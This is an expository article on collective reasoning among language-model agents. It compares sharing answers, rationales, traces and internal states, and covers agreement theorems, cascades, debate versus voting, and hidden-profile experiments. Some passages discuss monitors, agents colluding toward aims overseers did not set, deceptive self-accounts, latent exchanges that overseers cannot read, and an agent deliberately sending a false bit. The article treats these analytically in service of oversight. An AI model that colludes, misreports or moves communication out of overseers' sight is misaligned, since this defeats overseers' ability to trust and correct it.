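# Collective reasoning among AI systems and the sharing of reasoning traces

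## What AI systems can share, and what it means for an overseer to read it

In collective reasoning, several language models work on one problem and share some of what each produces along the way. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Developers group models to check one answer against another, or to split a job that is too long for a single model or that draws on information held in different places. What the models share affects both the quality of the result and how well the people responsible can work out afterwards why the group did what it did. An exchange that improves the result can make the group harder to understand.

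### Agents and the texts they write

An agent is a language model run in a loop with instructions, memory and often tools, so that it can act over many steps. On each pass, the model reads its instructions and the state of the task, then writes text. The surrounding program carries out any command in that text, such as a search or a file edit, and adds the result to what the model reads next. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the model as the agent's reasoning engine rather than the agent itself. The overseer is the person or organisation responsible for what the agents do.

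Before it answers or acts, a model often writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, for itself. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses C for the context, which holds the conversation and the task, R for the trace, and A for the final answer. The model is given C and writes R, then A. R is a sequence of sentences between two tags that mark it as thinking.

Reasoning traces can affect what an agent does. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents handled files, some of which were locked. The small model Qwen3-8B broke the rules on 49% of its attempts without fresh reasoning and on 6% with it. Giving it a table showing which files were locked lowered the rate only to 32%, and it often moved files that the table listed as locked. An agent that receives correct facts from another agent may therefore not have worked out what follows from them.

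A rationale is an explanation written for a reader, and it may differ from the trace. An agent that tried three methods and then guessed can still write a tidy rationale for the guess. A message is any text that one agent addresses to others, such as an answer, a rationale, a request or a pasted trace. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) notes that developers typically leave traces out of the message history, except around tool use. An overseer who keeps only the messages may therefore have none of the traces.

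### One problem and five things to share

Suppose two agents must pick a day in June for a public lecture. Both have the price list, on which the 4th is the cheapest day. Only the hall agent has the hall's calendar, which shows the hall free on the 4th, the 17th and the 23rd. Only the speaker agent has the speaker's diary, which shows the speaker free on the 9th, the 17th and the 30th. The only day that works is the 17th, and neither agent can find it alone. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. The facts everyone holds favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold.

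Splitting the facts between agents is also good experimental practice. If every agent saw the whole question, a better score might come from the extra computation rather than from combining information. *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests two agents on problems in which each holds one fragment of text. The answer is a single whole number that can be worked out only from both fragments together.

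The hall agent can send as little as a bare answer, "the 4th", which takes only a few tokens to write and read. The speaker agent can object that the speaker is away, but it cannot tell whether the hall agent had already allowed for that, and it has no other day to propose. Bare answers are enough for a majority vote, which works well when agents have the same information and make different mistakes. But in the lecture problem, a hundred copies of the hall agent would probably vote for the 4th. The record contains each agent's answer but not its reasons.

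With a rationale, the message becomes "the 4th, because the hall is free and no day costs less". This adds perhaps twenty tokens and gives the speaker agent grounds to think that the speaker's diary played no part in the choice and that its own fact is therefore decisive. The speaker agent still doesn't know the other free days, which the hall agent left out because they didn't support its choice. Small differences in instructions determine how much of this an overseer sees. The main prompt in *When Debate Helps* (2026) has each agent check its answer against those of its peers, write a short note on the agreement or disagreement that matters most for correctness, and put its final answer on the last line. An alternative prompt also has the agent compare and revise, but return only the final solution, so the agent can change its mind without giving a reason in its message.

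Now suppose the hall agent shares its full trace, which goes through the month: the 4th is free, the 9th is free, no, there is a wedding on the 9th, the 17th and the 23rd are free, the 4th is cheapest. The speaker agent can check these days against the diary and answer at once. But it can also make a new kind of mistake. The speaker is available on the 9th, so an agent that reads the trace carelessly could choose that day even though the hall agent had already ruled it out.

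Traces are long. Cui and colleagues report up to 2,000 tokens in a simulated kitchen and up to 8,000 in a game of crossing a grid with hazards. The sender has usually written the trace anyway, so the added expense falls on each agent that reads it. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, reckons that taking in a message requires about as much arithmetic as writing it did, though it goes faster, because a model processes a finished text in parallel and writes one token at a time. Then there is the waiting. Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues (2025), in *Group Think*, write the turn-by-turn exchange of traces as

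X₃ = Think(I, X₁, X₂),

where I is the problem and X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the traces of three agents. The third agent cannot start until the other two have finished. With N agents and K tokens each, the last trace is ready after N × K steps of writing. In return the overseer gets the fullest account that text can offer, including the abandoned ideas.

Agents can avoid the wait by reading each other's traces as they are being written. Each agent's next token then depends on the problem and on everything all the agents have written so far, and N traces take about K steps. As soon as "the 4th is free" appears, the speaker agent can write that the speaker is away, and the hall agent can drop its argument for the 4th mid-sentence. The speaker agent may also settle on the 9th before the hall agent mentions the wedding.

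One model writes several texts in parallel. A transformer, the standard design for language models, draws on earlier tokens through an operation called attention, and these methods let each text also draw on tokens in the others. *LaneRoPE* (Cesa, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common scheme that rotates each token's numbers by an angle to mark its position in a text. It adds a further rotation to mark which text the token belongs to, and its fine-tuning needs less than 0.5% more parameters. Hsu and colleagues point out that a model serving one user on a personal device spends most of its time fetching its weights from memory, so writing a few more texts need not slow it down.

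Such an exchange is hard to follow from separate transcripts of the agents, even if they preserve every word, because what each agent responds to depends on what the others had written by then. Unless the log records the step at which each token appeared, an overseer may not be able to see why the hall agent suddenly lost interest in the 4th.

Finally, the hall agent can send its numerical state instead of text. This is called internal-state exchange, or latent communication. Liu distinguishes several things that go by this name. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input, and a hidden state is the output of one complete layer. Activation is the general term for any intermediate result. The KV cache holds the stored keys and values that a transformer uses to access its earlier context. If the speaker agent receives the cache that the hall agent built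 while reading the calendar, it can use the calendar's contents much as if it had read the page itself, and may settle on the 17th without either agent writing about it.

Agents might share hidden states instead of text because a hidden state can hold more information than a token. By Liu's calculation, one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, the logarithm of the vocabulary's size, while a hidden state has room for more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the advantage because a message has many tokens, and Liu grants that a richer state is not the same as more useful information. A cache also grows with the length of the text and the number of layers. Sending it saves time only if setting up the transfer, moving the data, fitting it to the receiver and inserting it take less time than the writing and reading they replace. The two agents usually have to run on the same model, or on models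 connected by a trained adapter.

The overseer is left with only a block of numbers and an answer. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations, might recover a property from the block, but only one that somebody thought to look for in advance.

### How agents are arranged

In rounds of discussion, agents answer separately, see each other's responses, and answer again. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) uses a typical version for mathematics problems. The first prompt contains only the question and an instruction to think step by step. Each later prompt adds the reasoning and answers from the last round, without identities or roles, and asks the agent to recognise the right solution or, if all are wrong, write a new one. *When Debate Helps* adds a judge for tied votes. The reading adds up quickly. If five agents each write 8,000 tokens and read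 the other four responses, together they read 160,000 tokens a round.

A chain of handoffs uses fewer resources. For example, a planner passes a plan to a coder, and the coder passes a program to a critic. Each agent works from what the previous one handed on, so later agents can't see what an earlier one left out unless they can go back to the source. If a chain began with the hall agent's rationale, the 17th would be missing from the start.

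Many groups have a coordinator, an agent that divides the job, instructs sub-agents and assembles their replies. The sub-agents may never see each other's work, so the result depends heavily on how the coordinator words its requests. Suppose it asks one sub-agent for all the free days and another for all the days the speaker can manage. It can then compare the lists and find that the 17th is on both. If it had asked each for only the best day, it might have received the 4th and the 9th, which wouldn't show whether any day suits both.

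In the remaining arrangement, several agents read and write to a shared workspace, such as a file store, board or document, and they need not run at the same time. In *Federation over Text* (2026), agents solve problems, reflect on their solutions and extract reusable techniques. A library of insights makes such material available to other agents. The paper calls the extracts reasoning traces, but they are closer to rationales. One example is advice on when to use depth-first search, a way of exploring a network.

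Programs pooled partial results in this way long before language models. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a speech recogniser from Carnegie-Mellon University made of independent programs, called knowledge sources, that communicated only through a shared database called the blackboard. Each knowledge source ran when entries it could use appeared there, and it posted hypotheses, each with a time span, a credibility rating and links to the entries behind it. A scheduler ran whichever waiting action it estimated to be most useful. For a 2.25-second recording of "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", one program cut the sound into segments, another proposed syllable classes, and another looked up words, typically about 50 candidates per syllable, for further programs to join into phrases. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, the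 system interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly. In 1981 Victor Lesser, one of its designers, and Daniel Corkill extended the idea to networks of separate problem solvers that worked from incomplete local data and sent each other tentative partial results. The design was meant to correct errors as the solvers combined these results. An engineer could follow Hearsay-II's links from a conclusion back to the sound, but free text in a modern workspace has no such links unless somebody adds them.

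### Five questions about "interpretable"

Calling a group of agents interpretable to its overseer can mean at least five things, and a good result on one may not show whether the others hold.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) call the completeness of a single trace its coverage. They ask whether a person with the user's expertise could get from the trace to the model's output without adding any non-trivial step, and grade the trace from 0, for nothing but filler, to 4, for something like a full proof. A complete record of a group must include the agents' traces, their messages, the successive versions of shared files, and what each agent had read at each point. Zhu and colleagues, citing work from 2025, report that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning paths, intermediate states or exchanges between agents.

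Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a text. Emmons and colleagues grade it on the same scale, and they give a lower score to a trace in a different language from the prompt because they assume that the person who asked the question will be the first to check the model's reasoning. A legible trace can still skip the decisive step or be wrong, and a trace in cipher can have full coverage even though it has no legibility.

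Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues argue that it cannot be measured directly because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Much research has therefore turned to monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of an agent's behaviour from the material it receives. The monitor can do this without a full account of the computation. A monitor is a program, usually another model, that reads agents' traces, messages, actions or activations for an overseer. On an easy problem, the model may not need the trace at all, and the text may be a justification added afterwards. Emmons and colleagues therefore grade only traces from hard problems that the model got right.

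Another concern is attribution, or whether an overseer can trace an event to the agent that caused it. Zhu and colleagues describe a misperception at step t that narrows the reasoning at t+2, influences the choice of tool at t+4 and leads to a visible failure at t+7. An accurate explanation of the action at t+7 would still direct the overseer to the wrong step. The format of the exchange can make attribution harder. When agents see each other's solutions without names, as in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, only a separate log can show whose argument persuaded whom. Attribution matters most when agents collude, meaning that some of them coordinate toward an aim that the overseer did not set and would not accept. The evidence may lie in how several agents' actions fit together, and any single action may reveal little.

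Reading a thousand traces of 8,000 tokens each, or roughly six million words, would take a person about 400 hours at 250 words a minute. Overseers will have to give most of this reading to automated monitors, which also cost money. Cui and colleagues found it inefficient to call a monitor after every step of a long trace, so they trained models to write a marker whenever the working answer changed, and the monitor could run only at those points. Any such filter raises the question of completeness again, because somebody has to decide what the monitor may skip.

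### Clear traces, unclear group

Now suppose the calendar's entry for the 17th is ambiguous, and the agents plan the lecture in a shared document. The hall agent reasons that the hall is probably free and that someone should confirm it, and enters "17th: probably free". The speaker agent reads this, sees that the speaker is also available, and adds "17th: agreed". When the hall agent next reads the document, it sees that the date is agreed, infers that someone has confirmed the hall, and deletes "probably". A booking agent reads "17th: free, agreed" and sends the invitations.

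Every trace in this story can be complete, legible and faithful, and each agent drew a fairly reasonable conclusion from what it had read. The group still invited the public to a hall that nobody had checked, and no trace contains a decision to do so. The fault lies in the order of the edits, in which two agents each took the other's entry as confirmation. To find it, an overseer would need the earlier versions of the document and a record of when each agent read them.

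Zhu and colleagues argue on similar grounds that explaining the parts of a system does not explain the whole, and they call for tools that trace causes across agents and over time. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, are more hopeful. They concede that a single model is opaque, but argue that when models interact in natural language, what passes between them is unusually easy to read. A researcher can inspect the shared files or ask an agent why it acted. They cite a simulated society in which researchers used the agents' recorded memories to reconstruct how information spread. They also warn that agents' accounts of themselves can be deceptive, and want researchers to check them against other evidence.

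In the lecture case, the shared files would be far more useful than the interviews. The booking agent, if asked about the hall, would sincerely answer that it was free and agreed. The document's history would expose the mistake in minutes, provided that someone had kept it and thought to look. That is reasonable to expect with three agents and one document, but much less so with Moltbook, a social platform populated mainly by AI agents, whose archive Najarro and colleagues describe as running to millions of interactions over several months. Their argument also depends on the agents using language. If the hall agent had passed on its KV cache instead of text, no one could have noticed that the word "probably" was missing.

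## Mathematical results on sharing conclusions and sharing reasons

In the lecture problem, the answer "the 4th" alone gave the speaker agent almost no useful information. Economists began studying this kind of loss in the 1970s by asking what two reasoners can achieve if they share their conclusions but not their reasons. Their proofs, and newer ones about language models, hold for any agents that meet the assumptions, but it is usually harder to establish whether real agents meet them.

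### Reaching agreement by exchanging probabilities

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who each give a probability to the same event. A person's prior is that probability before any private evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The paper shows that if the two people have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, their posteriors are equal. People who trust each other make their posteriors common knowledge by telling each other what they are.

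To prove this, let P be the set of situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves possible. The first person's evidence divides P into parts. If it is common knowledge that this person's posterior is q₁, it must be q₁ in every part. The probability of the event given P is a weighted average of its probabilities given each part, so it is also q₁. By the same argument, this probability equals the second person's posterior, q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

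Two people can know each other's posterior probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely situations, a, b, c and d, where the event happens in a and d. The first person can tell only whether the situation is in the pair a and b or the pair c and d. The second can tell only whether it is d. In situation a, the first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. They can go on disagreeing because the second person cannot rule out c, where the first would not know whether the second's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

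Another of Aumann's examples shows that a probability does not reveal how much evidence it is based on. Two people want to estimate the chance that a coin will land heads on its next toss, and both initially consider every possible bias equally likely. One has seen a single toss land heads and puts the chance at 2/3, and the other has seen a single tail and puts it at 1/3. If each knows that the other saw one toss, they can infer the tosses from the numbers and both move to 1/2. But someone who has seen three heads and a tail also arrives at 2/3, and someone who has seen one head and three tails at 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, neither knows how much weight to give the other's number. They have to keep exchanging revised numbers until these match, whereas a list of the tosses would have given them the answer in one message.

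In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that this back-and-forth always ends in agreement if each person's evidence can take only finitely many forms. They also showed that, for any number n, there is a case in which the two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree at the next. Each repetition still conveys information, because it rules out evidence that would have made the speaker change their probability.

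Exact probabilities can have endless digits, so agents have to round them in practice. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that two agents with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Agreement to within 0.1 therefore takes about 100 bits, up to a constant factor. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) bounds the remaining disagreement when the agents have only approximate common knowledge that their posteriors lie within certain ranges.

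### Two coins and an uninformative agreement

Two agents can agree on a probability without combining their evidence. Suppose agent A sees the result of one fair coin toss, agent B sees the result of another, and the question is whether the coins match. Whatever each agent sees, the chance of a match is 1/2, so both report 1/2. They agree at once, their agreement is common knowledge, and exchanging probabilities again will change nothing. If A had instead told B that its coin landed heads, B would have known whether the coins matched.

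Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found in 1982 that such cases are rare. If the prior is drawn at random, then with probability 1 the exchange leads in one step to the answer that the agents would have reached by pooling their evidence. For example, if B's coin lands heads 51% of the time, A will report 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.49 after seeing tails, so B can infer A's coin from the number. But this works only if A reports the second decimal and B knows what it means. If the agents round to the nearest tenth, both reports become 0.5 and B again learns nothing about A's coin. Language models often give only an answer or a round number for their confidence, so the two-coin problem probably matters more for them than its zero probability suggests.

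*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the same point with two random bits. It also gives a condition, called rectangle substitutes, under which any exchange that leads to agreement also leads to an accurate answer. Roughly, each agent's evidence must be less useful to someone who already has the other's. Two thermometers in one room usually satisfy this. The two coins are the opposite case, because each is useless alone but together they settle the answer. The hidden profile in the lecture problem resembles the coins, because one agent's calendar is useful only when combined with the other's diary.

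Agents often tell each other which action they prefer, which conveys even less information than a probability. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) analyses agents that do this until they agree. They may need to exchange arbitrarily many bits even when a better protocol would need few. The value of the action they agree on can also fall exponentially with the problem's communication complexity, which is the number of bits the best protocol would need.

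An overseer who sees only the agents' stated probabilities can learn less from them than the agents can. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could have come from two perfectly rational agents with some common prior and some private evidence. The only exception is a dialogue in which one agent declares complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one of the paper's examples, the agents take turns reporting 1/4, four times in all, and then both move to 3/4. They change their estimates without any new outside evidence, because the fact that neither has reported 0 or 1 eventually rules out enough possibilities. An overseer would need to know what evidence each agent had to distinguish this dialogue from one between two faulty agents.

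### Cascades

Agents that choose one after another can lose evidence in a different way. Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, described the problem in 1992. In the standard model, one of two options is right, and both are equally likely at the start. Each agent gets a private signal that points to the right option two times in three. The agent also sees earlier agents' choices, but not their signals. It then chooses the option that looks more likely to be right, or tosses a coin if they look equally likely.

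The first agent follows its signal and is right with probability 2/3. If the second agent's signal agrees with the first choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel and it tosses a coin. The first two agents are therefore both right with probability

2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9,

and both wrong with probability

1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.

In the remaining 2/9 of cases they choose differently, and the third agent has to start afresh.

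Now suppose the first two chose the same option. The odds in its favour are 5 to 2, while a contrary private signal has odds of only 2 to 1 against it. The third agent therefore makes the same choice whatever its own signal, which means that its choice carries no information. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after it. This is an information cascade. The line eventually settles on one option, and the probability that it is the right one is

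(5/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 5/7, or about 71%.

That is only slightly better than one agent alone. The number depends on how agents break ties. If undecided agents follow their own signals instead of tossing a coin, it is 4/5, but it still doesn't approach 1 as the line grows.

Pooling the signals works much better. If five agents reveal theirs and go with the majority, they are right when at least three signals are right:

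10 × (2/3)³(1/3)² + 5 × (2/3)⁴(1/3) + (2/3)⁵ = 192/243, or about 79%.

In the line with coin tosses, the fifth agent is right with probability 173/243, or 71%, although the same five signals exist somewhere in the group. With seven pooled signals the figure is 83%. For N agents that are each right with probability p above 1/2, and that err independently, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, derive a lower bound on the success of a majority vote:

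1 − exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²).

With p = 2/3, a hundred agents are right at least 99.6% of the time, and the figure tends to 100% as N grows.

In a cascade, a hundred agents can agree unanimously based on about two signals, and a log of their choices would look like overwhelming support. Candid rationales could prevent this. An agent that posted "my own evidence favours B, but the first two chose A" would reveal its signal to every later agent. Collecting every agent's answer before showing any of them, as the first round of a typical multi-agent discussion does, would also help. How much language models actually defer to one another has to be measured experimentally.

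### The discursive dilemma

Even when agents share all their reasons, the group may have no coherent reason for its decision. Suppose three agents must decide whether to book the 17th for a lecture. They agree to book it only if the hall and the speaker are both free, but the records are ambiguous and the agents read them differently.

| | Is the hall free? | Is the speaker free? | Book the 17th? |
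|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority holds that the hall is free, that the speaker is free, and that the group should not book, which is inconsistent even though each agent's own views are consistent. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent group judgements on connected yes-or-no questions like these if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views and treats all agents alike and all questions alike.

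Suppose that the group votes on the last column and doesn't book, and the overseer asks why. The majority believed neither that the hall was taken nor that the speaker was away, so a monitor that summarised the most common opinion on each point would produce an account that favours booking. An accurate answer has to include that agents 2 and 3 had different objections and that the group voted on conclusions. If the agents had voted on the first two columns and drawn the conclusion from those results, the same opinions would have led them to book the date.

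The two procedures also differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. Suppose that each of three agents independently reads each record correctly two times in three. If the hall and the speaker are both free, the agents book 55% of the time when they vote on the reasons, but only 42% when they vote on the conclusion. If the hall is free but the speaker is away, they wrongly book 19% of the time when they vote on the reasons and 13% when they vote on the conclusion. Which procedure is better depends on whether it is worse to miss a possible date or to book the hall without a speaker. The record kept for the overseer should therefore include the voting rule as well as the arguments.

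### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Developers usually have agents discuss a problem before voting, hoping this will correct mistakes. Using a mathematical model of this practice, Choi and colleagues found that discussion does not, on average, change how strongly each agent believes in the right answer.

Each agent has a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. In each round, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer from those, so its chance of giving each answer matches its belief in that answer. It then adds one to an answer's number each time that answer appears among its own and its neighbours' answers. This is the Pólya urn, an old model in probability theory in which someone draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same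 colour.

Take three agents that see all of each other's answers. Each starts with 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. On average, two of the three answers in the first round are right. An agent that sees two right answers and one wrong one moves to 4 and 2, and its belief is still 2/3. In a lucky round with three right answers it rises to 5/6, and in an unlucky round with none it falls to 1/3. The average over all rounds is exactly 2/3. In general, if an agent's numbers add up to S, its belief is p, and its n neighbours also have an average belief of p, then its expected belief after a round is

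(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale.

The result requires the average belief of an agent and its neighbours to equal the agent's own belief. This condition holds when identical agents all see each other's answers, when agents work alone, and when identical agents form closed groups. It can fail when the agents form a line or a ring, because after one round they have seen different answers. When agents start with different beliefs, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for the group's combined belief if all agents see each other's answers and hold their beliefs equally firmly.

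Discussion can make a vote less accurate even when the average belief stays the same. In the three-agent example, a vote before any discussion is right with probability 20/27, or 74.1%. After one round of discussion, the average belief is still 2/3, but a new vote is right only 72.4% of the time. All three agents have seen the same answers and moved in the same direction, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out.

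The model's weakness is that its agents only count answers, so a sound proof counts as much as a confident mistake. The update also treats a peer's answer as new evidence, although every agent started with the same belief and none holds a private fact. The martingale result would not hold if agents could recognise a good argument, or if they were working on a hidden profile, where members hold different facts. The theorem therefore describes groups that exchange only conclusions, or that exchange reasons but ignore their quality, and it doesn't show whether groups of language models behave this way.

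Choi and colleagues also ran experiments in which five copies of a small model answered seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense, sentence completion and human preferences. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a vote without discussion 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The largest gap was in arithmetic, where the Qwen agents scored 99% by voting and 76% after two rounds of debate in which every agent saw all the answers. Debate did better in some cases, such as the medical questions, where the Qwen agents scored 80.5% after two rounds and 79.4% by voting.

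The average accuracy of individual agents stayed mostly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts, but the models did not behave exactly like the urn. The Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds on formal logic, and the Llama agents' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% between the first two rounds of arithmetic.

Other experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that discussion would be worthwhile if agents kept their correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so they also tried letting agents keep an answer that matched the previous majority, or copy the majority 30% of the time. Both rules improved the average score of debate, but neither reached the 76.9% scored by a vote without discussion.

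They also found that a formatting problem could reverse the comparison between debate and voting. With an older method of extracting the models' answers, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75% to 67%. When they told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%. Some previously reported gains from debate may have come from differences in how well a program could find the answers in the text.

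These were mostly small models from 2024, limited to 512 tokens per response. A few extra tests with GPT-4 gave differences of about a percentage point. The results are good evidence that any claimed benefit of debate should be measured against a vote among the same number of agents, but they are much weaker evidence about current models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### What communication can do when the input is split

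In the results so far, every agent could in principle attempt the whole problem. Communication has a different role when the input is too long for one agent, or when each agent has only a piece of it. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, derive bounds for this case. They divide an input of length N equally among w agents, all running the same idealised transformer, and measure three quantities. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and represents waiting time. Size is the total number of steps all agents take. The communication budget is the number of steps at which an agent sends a token.

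One agent can always simulate the whole group by playing each agent in turn, with the same total work up to a constant factor. Adding agents therefore can't reduce the total work much, but it can shorten the wait or allow a longer input. Shortening the wait also requires communication. If a task needs only a fixed number of messages, regardless of the input's length or the number of agents sharing it, one agent could already solve it in a fixed number of steps.

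The table gives the growth rates for three tasks, leaving out constant factors.

| Task | Depth | Communication | Total work | What more agents add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | constant | constant | w | longer inputs |
| State tracking | N/w + log w | w | N | longer inputs and a shorter wait |
| k-hop reasoning | k | k | w × k | longer inputs |

In recall, the agents look up the value for a given key, such as a person's phone number in a directory. Each agent searches its own part of the directory, which a transformer can do in one step of attention. The agent that finds the number sends it to a manager.

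In state tracking, the agents work out the result of a long series of changes, such as the position after a list of chess moves. The simplest case is parity, where they determine whether a string of bits has an odd or an even number of 1s. Each agent finds the parity of its own part of the string. The agents then combine their results in pairs and repeat this until one result remains. For 1,024 bits, one agent needs about 1,024 steps, while 32 agents need about 37, with 32 steps to process their own parts in parallel and 5 to combine the results. Every agent must send at least one message because any part of the string can change the answer.

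In k-hop reasoning, the agents follow a chain of k facts. To find the friend of b's boss, they first ask everyone who b's boss is. One agent replies "a", and they then ask who a's friend is. They can't ask the second question until the first is answered, so adding agents doesn't make this faster. In the worst case, the facts alternate between two agents, and the number of messages has to grow with k. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that the depth of this method is also the best possible, to within a logarithmic factor.

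The theory allows any number of agents from 1 to N, so in practice the models' context limits set the minimum. If each agent can read 100,000 tokens, a million-token input needs at least ten agents.

These bounds help explain how communication can be essential even though Choi and colleagues found that discussion added little. Voting removes random mistakes from a task that each agent can already do, but it does not extend what the agents can compute. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if agents each read a whole string of N bits, write only about log N steps of reasoning, and vote, the number of agents needed to get parity right every time grows almost exponentially with N. With the pairwise method, N agents can do it in the same number of steps.

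The proofs assume agents that never slip, and small error rates add up quickly. In the pairwise method for parity, N − 1 calls to the model each have some probability ε of returning the wrong bit. The final answer is wrong when an odd number of calls fail, which has probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^(N−1)) / 2.

When ε is one in a thousand and there are 1,024 bits, the answer is wrong 44% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Giving each call 32 bits instead of 2 would cut the number of calls to 33 and the error rate to about 3%, if the longer calls were no less reliable.

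In tests with Llama models, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the pairwise method beat voting on parity, especially for long strings. On k-hop questions, the step-by-step method generally beat voting, but voting sometimes won on the shortest chains, which had four hops. The researchers fixed the communication pattern in advance, so the tests show that models can follow a good protocol, but not whether they would find one. The theory also doesn't cover methods in which every agent can see every other agent's tokens, such as Hsu and colleagues' Group Think.

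The three tasks leave an overseer with very different records. The messages in a k-hop task contain the whole chain of intermediate answers, because the agents cannot do the task without sending them. In the pairwise method, each message is a partial result that an overseer could check against the part of the input it came from. In recall, the only message is the answer, so the overseer has to check it against the agent's source.

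### Copies of one model

Developers often build groups from copies of a single model. These results assume a common prior, independent errors and honesty, and copies meet some of these assumptions better than others.

Copies of a model come closer to having a common prior than most people do. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against common priors among people, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. Copies have the same weights, so many differences between them come from what they have read. But an instruction such as "you are the sceptical reviewer" changes an agent's answers without giving it any evidence about the question, and the common-prior assumption then fails. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, prove an agreement theorem without the usual common prior, but it still requires probabilities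 that are consistent under the rules of conditional probability, and a language model's stated probabilities may not be. Even when copies do share a prior, they can quickly agree on a wrong answer if that prior is wrong.

The assumption that copies of a model most clearly violate is that their errors are independent. Random sampling makes copies give different answers to the same question, and voting can remove this variation, but all copies share whatever the model learned wrongly. Suppose that each copy is right two times in three overall, as in the cascade example, but that on a quarter of questions all copies share a misconception and answer wrongly. On the other questions, each is independently right 8/9 of the time. A majority vote of five copies is then right 74% of the time, compared with 79% if all errors were independent, and adding more copies cannot raise the group's accuracy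 above 75%. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work by Estornell and Liu in which debating models often converged on the majority's opinion even when it was a common misconception.

The general version of the voting theorem by Choi and colleagues has the same limitation. The right answer must be the most likely one, though agents can choose it less than half the time. With enough votes, even a small lead is enough for the group to reliably choose the right answer. For example, with four options, a 40% chance of the right answer and a 30% chance of the next most likely, the theorem's guarantee begins to apply above 400 agents. If a wrong answer is the most likely, adding copies makes the group more likely to choose it.

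Copies with the same weights aren't necessarily honest with each other either. They can have different instructions and aims, and one that reads a malicious document may start to report falsely. Aumann's agents have to trust each other's numbers, and the protocols for split inputs have no defence against a false message. In the pairwise method for parity, one agent that deliberately flips its bit reverses the final answer, however many honest agents there are. An overseer could catch the false bit by recomputing that agent's part from the original input, but not by reading the other agents' messages.

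## Experiments in which each agent holds part of the evidence

Agents that each hold part of the evidence can in theory combine it with a few honest messages, but each agent has to mention the right fact, often without knowing that the others lack it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how well people do this, and since 2025 several research teams have given language models the same kind of task.

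### The hidden-profile method

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two candidates had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Each member read a different two, so the group still had all eight between them.

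When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose A. When the facts were divided, only 18% did, although the researchers had warned the students that other members might know things they didn't. Discussion didn't help, as support for A among individual students fell from 25% to 20% in one version with divided facts and from 21% to 17% in the other.

Because all the groups had the same question and collectively held the same facts, this comparison can distinguish a failure to pool facts from a failure to reason. Students who saw the whole profile could usually pick the best candidate, so the question wasn't too hard. The other groups must have gone wrong in what they told each other or in how they used what they heard.

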